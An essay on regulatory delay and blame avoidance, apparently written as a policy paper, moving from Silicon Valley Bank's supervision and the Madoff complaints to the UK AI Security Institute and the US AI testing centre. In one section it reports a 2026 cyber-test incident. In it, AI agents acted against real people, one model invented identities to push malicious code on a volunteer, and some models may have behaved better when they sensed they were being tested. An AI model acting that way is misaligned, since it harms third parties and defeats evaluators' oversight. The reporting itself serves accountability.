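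### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into that industry, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, just as customers began to spend their savings. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

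On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank. In May the deposit insurer estimated its loss at about $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor, through its regional bank in San Francisco. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, shows that examiners had found many of the problems.

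| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | The bank managed interest-rate risk poorly and had repeatedly broken its own limits | Gave informal advice and kept the grade at "satisfactory" |
| 2021 | Its computer systems had serious weaknesses | Told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement, then dropped it |
| November 2021 | It had basic failings in how it planned for withdrawals | Issued six findings but did not lower its grade |
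| May 2022 | Its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate | Issued three findings |
| August 2022 | The same problems persisted | Lowered its grade for the first time since at least 2017 and began work on an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Its interest-rate forecasts were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |
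| February 2023 | The bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's Board in Washington |

Supervisors began drafting an enforcement agreement with Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) more than seven months earlier but had not finished it when the bank failed. By then SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and examiners had marked 12 of them for immediate attention.

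The panic spread to Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later. Signature had different state and federal supervisors from SVB but also relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Depositors therefore seem to have looked more for banks that resembled SVB than for banks that shared its regulator, whereas Morrison and White's model would suggest the reverse.

### Why the supervisors waited

Examiners' errors are part of the explanation. Until 2022 they graded SVB's liquidity as "strong", partly because a standard measure treated its large business accounts as stable. Federal Reserve OIG investigators thought supervisors had assumed the customers were loyal. Examiners also had little time to supervise the bank, and the hours scheduled for this fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020. But a larger, more specialised team took over in 2021 and soon recognised that the bank was badly run,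 so ignorance and short staffing explain the early grades better than the later delay.

In autumn 2021 the new team considered grading the bank's governance as deficient. The team and other officials decided it lacked the evidence, because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff interviewed by the Federal Reserve said supervisors were reluctant to overturn a recent rating and believed that they, not banks, now carried the burden of proof.

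The delay looks like a small-scale case of Boot and Thakor's model, since a downgrade implies that the last rating was wrong. But here the people judging the examiners were inside the Fed. Board staff in Washington helped decide the bank's ratings and also graded the San Francisco office's work, so examiners had good reason not to act before Board staff did. Board staff rated the office's large-bank supervision "strong" for 2022. Fear of a panic cannot explain the delay, because the downgrade and the findings were confidential.

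Political control explains another part of this restraint. After 2017 a new vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, wanted to reduce the burden on banks. There was no written policy of holding back, but staff felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. They dropped the 2021 enforcement agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog called such conclusions the review's most interesting and most nebulous.

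Quarles cannot be the whole explanation, because supervisors were slow to act both before and after his term as vice chair. The slow drafting of the enforcement agreement came after his term ended in October 2021. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in 2023 that a review commissioned by the New York Fed in 2009 had criticised supervisors' deference to banks and a culture of consensus that caused delay. The Fed never formally completed that review or a similar one from 2010, and circulated both mostly among its own staff. In 2011 the inspector general examined 35 failures of smaller banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late.

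Weaker rules mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. A 2018 law let the Fed apply lighter standards to banks of SVB's size, and the Fed did so in 2019. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to act. The review concluded that tougher standards "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the conservative think tank American Action Forum, puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. On either view, the bank's managers were also at fault, because they removed its protection against rising rates and changed their model's assumptions when the model showed too much risk.

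A witness argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors were "plenty assertive – just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing". The open findings give this some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Still, the findings about the board and risk management were correct and important, and supervisors could have done more to enforce them.

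The evidence for capture is weaker. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day the bank failed. But regional Fed directors have no role in supervision, and the 2023 review found no unethical behaviour by supervisors. Becker had also lobbied Congress to lighten the rules for banks like SVB, and industry influence is easier to see in the law than in the examiners' decisions.

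### Competing inquiries

Blame avoidance may also have shaped the inquiries into SVB. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, had become vice chair for supervision in July 2022 and favoured tighter rules. His review blamed Board policies from before his arrival. Michelle Bowman, who has held the post since June 2025, had supported the looser rules of 2019. She called for an independent review in June 2023 and announced its first findings in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*.

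That review, by the consultancy Starling, concluded that staff "knew, or should have known" about the bank's main weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). It also found deep cultural failures, Once reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026). The preliminary report adds little independent evidence so far because it mostly assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026).

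Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that Starling's investigator had promised "facts, not politics", but some observers doubted it. After the findings came out, Appel (2026) replied in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* that the Board's own decisions had made the failure possible. The two accounts are compatible, because examiners can be slow by habit and even slower when their superiors want less regulation.

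### Madoff and the complaints nobody checked

SVB's supervisors held back from acting on problems they had found themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, failed to check what outsiders told it about Bernard Madoff. Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, and confessed in December 2008. Investors lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in.

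The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. One came in three versions from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and concluded that they were impossible. In 2005 he sent the SEC a long memo titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, in which he argued, among other things, that Madoff's supposed strategy needed more options than existed in the market.

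SEC offices in Washington and New York examined Madoff's firm at about the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. A call there would have exposed the fraud, but nobody checked whether the trades had taken place. FINRA, the industry-funded body that also oversaw Madoff's brokerage, missed the fraud too.

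The inspector general blamed inexperience and poor planning, and found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced the inquiries. A former SEC official had married Madoff's niece, but the report concluded that their relationship had not affected the examinations. But staff knew that Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and some distrusted Markopolos's motives.

Reputation may have made it easier to neglect the complaints. Wrongly accusing a famous financier would have embarrassed the SEC immediately, whereas ignoring a private memo would embarrass it only if the fraud came to light. Leaver's utility commissioners feared complaints because the companies would make them public. Markopolos tried to interest journalists, but few people heard him before 2008. Even afterwards, the SEC dismissed nobody over the case, although it disciplined eight employees. Incompetence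 remains the simplest explanation, because a regulator worried about its reputation could easily have protected itself by phoning the clearing house.

### Regulators who compete for banks

American banks can often choose their regulator by changing their legal form, which gives regulators a reason to be lenient that has little to do with public reputation. The clearest case is the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose revenue came from fees on the banks it oversaw. Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of it. A 2011 Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but that the agency had not forced the bank to improve. Washington Mutual became the largest American bank ever to fail, and Congress abolished the agency.

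*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compares how state and federal examiners grade the same banks, using the fixed schedule on which many state-chartered banks alternate between the two. Federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners. States that were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures. The difference in grading was related to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. That counts against a simple version of regulatory capture, though a regulator worried about local jobs will often do what local banks want.

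The Fed did not depend on fees from SVB, yet its examiners also found problems and delayed acting on them. Supervisors can therefore hold back even without competition among regulators, though competition can make forbearance worse.

The best evidence that fear of blame delays bank closures comes from their timing around elections. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Brown and Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence just before an election than just after one. An approaching election doesn't make a failing bank less costly to keep open, so the timing suggests that politicians were avoiding an embarrassing announcement. The finding applies more directly to governments than to independent supervisors.

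### Tightening and loosening

Bank failures usually lead to stricter rules. After the crisis of 2007–08, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set tougher standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The Fed began regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and steadily added supervisors until 2016. Then attention moved to the cost of the rules. From 2016 to 2022, banks' assets grew by 37%, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

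SVB's collapse led to only a brief tightening. In July 2023 regulators proposed large increases in capital requirements for big banks, and banks responded with an unusually public advertising campaign. Barr offered a much smaller increase in 2024, but regulators never adopted it. Under Bowman, the Fed has since used SVB's failure to argue for narrower supervision. Bowman said in *Modernizing financial regulation* in July 2026, "More findings do not equal better supervision".

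In October 2025 the Fed published principles that tell supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks, according to a Bowman speech republished by the BIS, an organisation of central banks. It has begun reviewing all its outstanding safety findings, Starling Trust reported. It has also proposed publishing the models behind its stress tests, according to Senate testimony by Bowman (2026). Publishing them makes the tests fairer, but it also lets banks see in advance how they will be tested and prepare accordingly. In October 2026 the Fed said it would put one leader in charge of supervision in each of five regions, and that it planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

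Giving each region a single leader could shorten the search for consensus that delayed action on SVB, but other changes could make such delays worse. According to *Fed Vice Chair Highlights Recent Regulatory Reforms and Monetary Policy Concerns*, the Fed has revised its ratings for large banks so that a bank with one deficient rating out of three can still count as "well managed". SVB's parent company had one deficient rating out of three in August 2022, seven months before it failed.

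Supervision changed direction when the president appointed a different vice chair. Political control explains this better than a reputation theory that considers only the public, which would have predicted stricter supervision after such an expensive failure. The new focus on material risks addresses a fair criticism of the SVB examiners, who spent a lot of time on less urgent problems. But examiners must now show that a weakness threatens a bank's finances, and one of the main reasons they acted too late at SVB was that they wanted more evidence.

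## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything, unlike the Federal Reserve, which could have ordered Silicon Valley Bank to fix its problems but was slow to do so. The Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before public release, when it has access only to the models that developers agree to share.

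### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, gave it £100 million, and made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

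Hood would count this as an agency strategy, because it assigns the blame for a harmful release to someone else in advance. But there was also a good scientific reason for it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testing methods are too new to support a confident assurance that a model is safe.

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 (Hogarth, 2024, *Third progress report*). It now reports more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has a smaller budget and has halted its publications. In 2023 ministers promised to continue the institute's funding for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. The government's website lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, but the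 institute's own site still places it in the science department.

On 14 February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published work on bias. It had asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

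The new name also suited Britain's relations with the United States. Three days before the announcement, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. British ministers wanted American investment and needed American companies to cooperate with the institute. Given the timing, they probably had the Americans in mind, but the name also fitted the institute's work on cyberattacks and weapons, which had been on its agenda from the start.

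### What each audience can withhold

Leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A developer can refuse, allow only a few days for testing, or release the model regardless of the results. Other groups can also help or hinder the institute's work.

| Audience | What it can give or withhold |
|---|---|
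| Ministers | Money, computing power and the backing of the prime minister's office |
| AI companies | Early access to models, including versions with their safeguards switched off |
| Researchers | Skilled staff, and a judgement on whether the tests are any good |
| Allied governments | Joint testing, and their acceptance of companies' cooperation with Britain |
| Press and public | Attention, which gives ministers a reason to keep paying |

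Companies cooperate partly because the institute can run tests they cannot, including some that require secret knowledge about weapons, which only governments hold. The institute's leaders have run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director until 2026 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A developer that submits a model may learn about a flaw before criminals find it. It can also tell customers and legislators that independent experts have examined the model.

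That last benefit depends on the institute's reputation, since a test by an obscure office would impress few people. Its technical reputation therefore helps it get the cooperation that the FDA can require by law. Access to new models lets the institute's staff improve their tests and attracts more good researchers, which makes its approval of a company's methods more valuable. After a few months without new models, its staff would be studying systems that developers had already replaced, and its reputation could decline.

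### What the institute publishes

In its 2024 policy, the institute said it would publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare for the tests. It does not guarantee the accuracy of the feedback it gives companies, and it describes itself as a "secondary check".

Its early findings were fairly mild. In the same paper it reported that language models and web search often gave users much the same information, but that users broke one model's safeguards immediately with basic techniques. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced its first technical post on model tests, which covered unnamed models already on the market.

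By December 2026 the institute was naming models and publishing much more alarming results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, without human help, broke into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

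The institute noted several limits to this result. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test does not show what an ordinary user could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, was less restrained on social media, where he wrote, "The models blew through them the first time we tested."

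The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, but published the result about two weeks after the launch. The findings also supported OpenAI's own judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability, so although they were bad news about the technology, they did little to embarrass the company.

Much less is public about what the institute tells developers in private. The UK government says in a factsheet on the institute's first trends report that test findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies, security agencies and other governments. The 2024 policy does not specify who decides what counts as proprietary, or whether a company may comment on a draft. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an unpublished finding was dangerous to reveal, unimportant, or merely awkward for the developer.

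### A test that reached real people

In the summer of 2026 the institute had to report a failure of its own. It had given AI agents access to the live internet during a cyber test to mimic a real attack. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a testing system. They reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 the agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions they listed, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In one case Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code. The programmer did not accept it, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

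The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem. It admitted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, described tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and said most testing could resume. The institute also described the incident, accurately, as one of several across the industry, which is a familiar way of spreading the blame.

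Anthropic and the institute then published separate investigations on the same day, 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations, and the company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested. The two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised they were being tested. The difference matters commercially because only better training would give customers much reassurance.

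### Washington asks to go first

Between those two sets of reports, the institute lost access to new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations had received access.

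On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Stan, an unnamed official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

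Anthropic appeared to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 it had said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad. OpenAI's response is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not test the models both companies launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

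The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request within weeks. American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters summary of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately commented. The institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is consistent with the Telegraph's story, since OpenAI had not yet released that model. The institute's December report covers only OpenAI's models, but the institute expects to test other companies' models in future.

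The American request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 better than retaliation does, because the request also covered OpenAI and Anthropic went on to investigate the August incident in public. Retaliation could seem plausible because the institute had named the model's predecessor as the worst offender in that incident only four weeks earlier. Washington may also have worried about sending powerful models to a tester that had just lost control of some, though the official quoted by Politico did not give that as a reason. The US government could close off the institute's access for its own reasons, without passing a law or finding fault with its work. British ministers appear to have noticed the problem. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that they were preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

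### Criticising the companies it depends on

A body that needs developers' permission to test their systems has a reason to go easy on them. The utility commissioners Leaver studied avoided decisions that a company would complain about, and an AI developer can also refuse access. The institute's own statements give some support to this worry, since it says it wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers and decides case by case what to publish. But a friendly approach can also get problems fixed. A developer that learns privately of a gap in its safeguards can close it before anyone exploits it, while immediate publication might help attackers.

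The August report is evidence that the institute does not soften its criticism, since it named two of the institute's most important suppliers and said what their models had done. But the institute also had its own reasons to publish these details. It had to explain why its test had reached real people, and the models' behaviour was part of the explanation. The people affected might also have come forward if it had said nothing. The October disagreement with Anthropic is stronger evidence, because the incident was already public by then and the institute could have accepted the company's interpretation with little harm to itself.

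Developers can also limit criticism by giving testers too little time, without asking for changes to the report. In *Early lessons*, the institute estimated that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report, and that the most thorough tests take several weeks. If a company offers only a few days, the findings will be tentative even if the testers are willing to criticise it.

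A proper test of this prediction would compare how the institute treats different developers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its maker cannot punish the institute by withdrawing access. If the institute criticised the safeguards of open-weight models more harshly than equally weak safeguards on closed ones, its dependence on closed developers for access would be a likely cause. Drafts of its reports, with any changes that companies requested, would be even better evidence. The institute has not published enough to make either comparison.

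### The rewards of alarming results

The institute also has a reason to make its findings sound serious, because its funding depends on showing a continuing need, and evidence of danger clearly demonstrates that need. The government factsheet lists reputation among the reasons for publishing the trends report, which is meant to "highlight the world-leading technical work" of the institute as well as to inform debate.

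Press coverage suggests that alarming results do bring the institute esteem. In May 2026, a month after the institute reported on an earlier version of Mythos, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. In August, Eastern Eye wrote that critics had once expected the institute to slow innovation or duplicate companies' work, but that the debate had changed after tests revealed models attempting cyberattacks and hiding their actions. Even an incident the institute partly caused seems to have strengthened the case for having it.

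Two favourable articles are a small sample, and there is little sign yet that praise has brought the institute more money or legal power. Praise also did not protect it from Washington in September. The institute's reports have become more alarming, but that does not show that it exaggerates, because models have become much better at hacking. When their abilities were modest in 2024, the institute reported that. It also published the limits of its December result, which it would have left out if it were only trying to frighten people.

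Evidence is missing on the tests that found nothing remarkable. If the institute published those less often, readers would overestimate the danger even if every individual report were accurate. Outsiders could check for this if the institute listed every model it had tested, with dates and a note of which results remained private. The list would also show whether bad news about a model's abilities reached the public more often than bad news about a company's safeguards. An institute that wanted to impress the public without offending developers would be likely to produce that pattern.

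## The US testing centre for AI under White House direction

Like Britain's institute, its American counterpart tests frontier models but has no power to block their release. It has less money, no permanent director and, since June 2026, much less freedom to publish. The White House has also become increasingly involved in running it.

### Three names

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

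With the first name, which matched the British institute's at the time, the US government signalled to researchers and allied governments that it was looking for dangers too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reads the second name as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The new name would have reassured companies that feared regulation. The centre's work seems to have changed less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety.

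The centre's third name followed a government-wide change in vocabulary. President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST also retitled its general page on AI, so the new name is weak evidence of any plan specific to the centre.

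Still, "innovation" now comes before "standards" in the centre's name, which commits it to advancing innovation. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." A tester who finds a serious danger in an American model may slow the country down in that race. CAISSI's name exposes it to the same suspicion that the FAA faced while it had a duty to promote aviation.

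### A small budget and three heads in four months

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Even with the loan included, the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

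In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which unnamed people said that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. They said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

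The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. On that account, he was still completing the formalities of joining. Either way, Burns lost the job before he could publish any unwelcome findings. If the Post's sources are right, the objection was to his former employer, which is a difficulty for a centre that needs people who have worked on frontier models.

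His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and was advising Commerce's deputy secretary. Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on the record on 20 July and named Arvind Raman as acting director. Raman had become director of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job too. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

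### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The Journal's report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying on the record that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

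According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold some details. The British institute keeps its methods confidential for similar reasons, but still tells the public roughly what a model can do. There may also have been a dispute over responsibilities, since some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

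CAISI had published an evaluation only a month before the pause, so lack of staff does not explain it. That evaluation, described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, covered the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested. A broader evaluation in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and raised concerns about censorship. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the centre had published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models with its British counterpart.

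The centre has published some of its work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In July the centre and the British institute released a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In December the centre was inviting comments, due by 22 February 2027, on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

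The models named in these later items are all Chinese. If that pattern holds for everything the centre has released since June, the pause has mainly hidden its findings on American models. Security could explain this, because anyone can download and test many of the Chinese models, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal something new to attackers. But the pattern also suits the administration politically. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the Kimi K3 assessment on social media as proof that the United States was still ahead, and a report that an American model was dangerous would have been harder to promote.

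CAISI also seems to have stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a subject on which it had criticised them before. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited press reports of this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study the subject and publish as appropriate. Protecting American secrets or wishing to flatter American companies hardly explains the omission.

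### Questions from Congress

The first public challenge came from the president's own party. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. The letter praised the centre's already published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models and said that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

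Democrats asked wider questions in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators asked which agencies and officials judged a model's risk, what standards they used, and whether independent experts could take part. The senators addressed the letter to six people, including the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce and the White House chief of staff, which suggests that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

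Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall and the block on publishing reports. He also asked about the removal of information on the centre's testing agreements with technology companies. Transformer reported that in May the department took down a section of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that the department gave no reason. Khanna's letter cites public reporting and treats both directors as having been forced out, but the department has confirmed only that Fall resigned.

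In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It has also been secretive about its voluntary framework for testing AI. It finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Cairncross's office later declined to give a nonprofit key documents about it, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

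### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. Reuters, which relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

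The plan may have formalised an existing arrangement. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job. If so, one of the centre's managers helped stop its public reports in June, and Budd's letter asking for the reports to resume went to both men running it.

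In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press didn't say whether the three officials had moved. No official has confirmed either version on the record. There is fairly good evidence that the White House is directing some of the centre's work, but it is much less clear who gives the instructions.

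### Credit, blame and unwelcome findings

Politicians who want to avoid blame usually hand an awkward job to someone else, which Hood calls an agency strategy. The White House has instead taken over direction of the centre. If a model the centre tested later causes a disaster, the president's staff will find it harder to say they had no part in the testing. The change therefore looks more like an effort to control decisions than to avoid blame for them.

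But secrecy reduces that risk. If the results are unpublished, outsiders could not tell after a disaster whether the testers had missed the danger or officials had ignored a warning. The White House could blame the testers, who would have no public record to defend themselves. When the results are good, as with Kimi K3, a cabinet secretary can announce them.

The centre also struggles to show its competence. According to Transformer, documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's smaller staff may have found fewer, or the companies may have left its findings out. Specialists in Washington know its skill well, but a legislator deciding whether to defend it has little recent work to look at. In Krause and Corder's study, stability and a reputation for competence were associated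 with resistance to political pressure. CAISI has had little stability and has lost one of the main ways of earning such a reputation.

Secrecy could discourage testers from reporting flaws. Suppose a tester suspects that a model has a serious flaw and would lose 3 units of goodwill with superiors by reporting it. If the report is public and the flaw turns out to be real, the tester gains 15 units of professional standing. Reporting then helps the tester's career on average if the chance of a real flaw is above 3/15, or 20%. If the report stays secret and the tester gets only a third of that credit, or 5 units, the threshold rises to 3/5, or 60%. The tester would then not report a flaw with a 40% chance of being real.

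Secrecy can also make it easier to be candid, because a private warning embarrasses nobody. If secrecy cut the downside of reporting from 3 units to 1, the threshold would drop back to 20%. At CAISSI this benefit is probably small, since the people who receive the warnings can also remove the staff who write them. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked not to be named because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

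Critics quoted in that story worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and many scientists would report a danger even if it hurt their careers. But if someone did soften a finding, the public would be unlikely to find out.

### The case for moving closer

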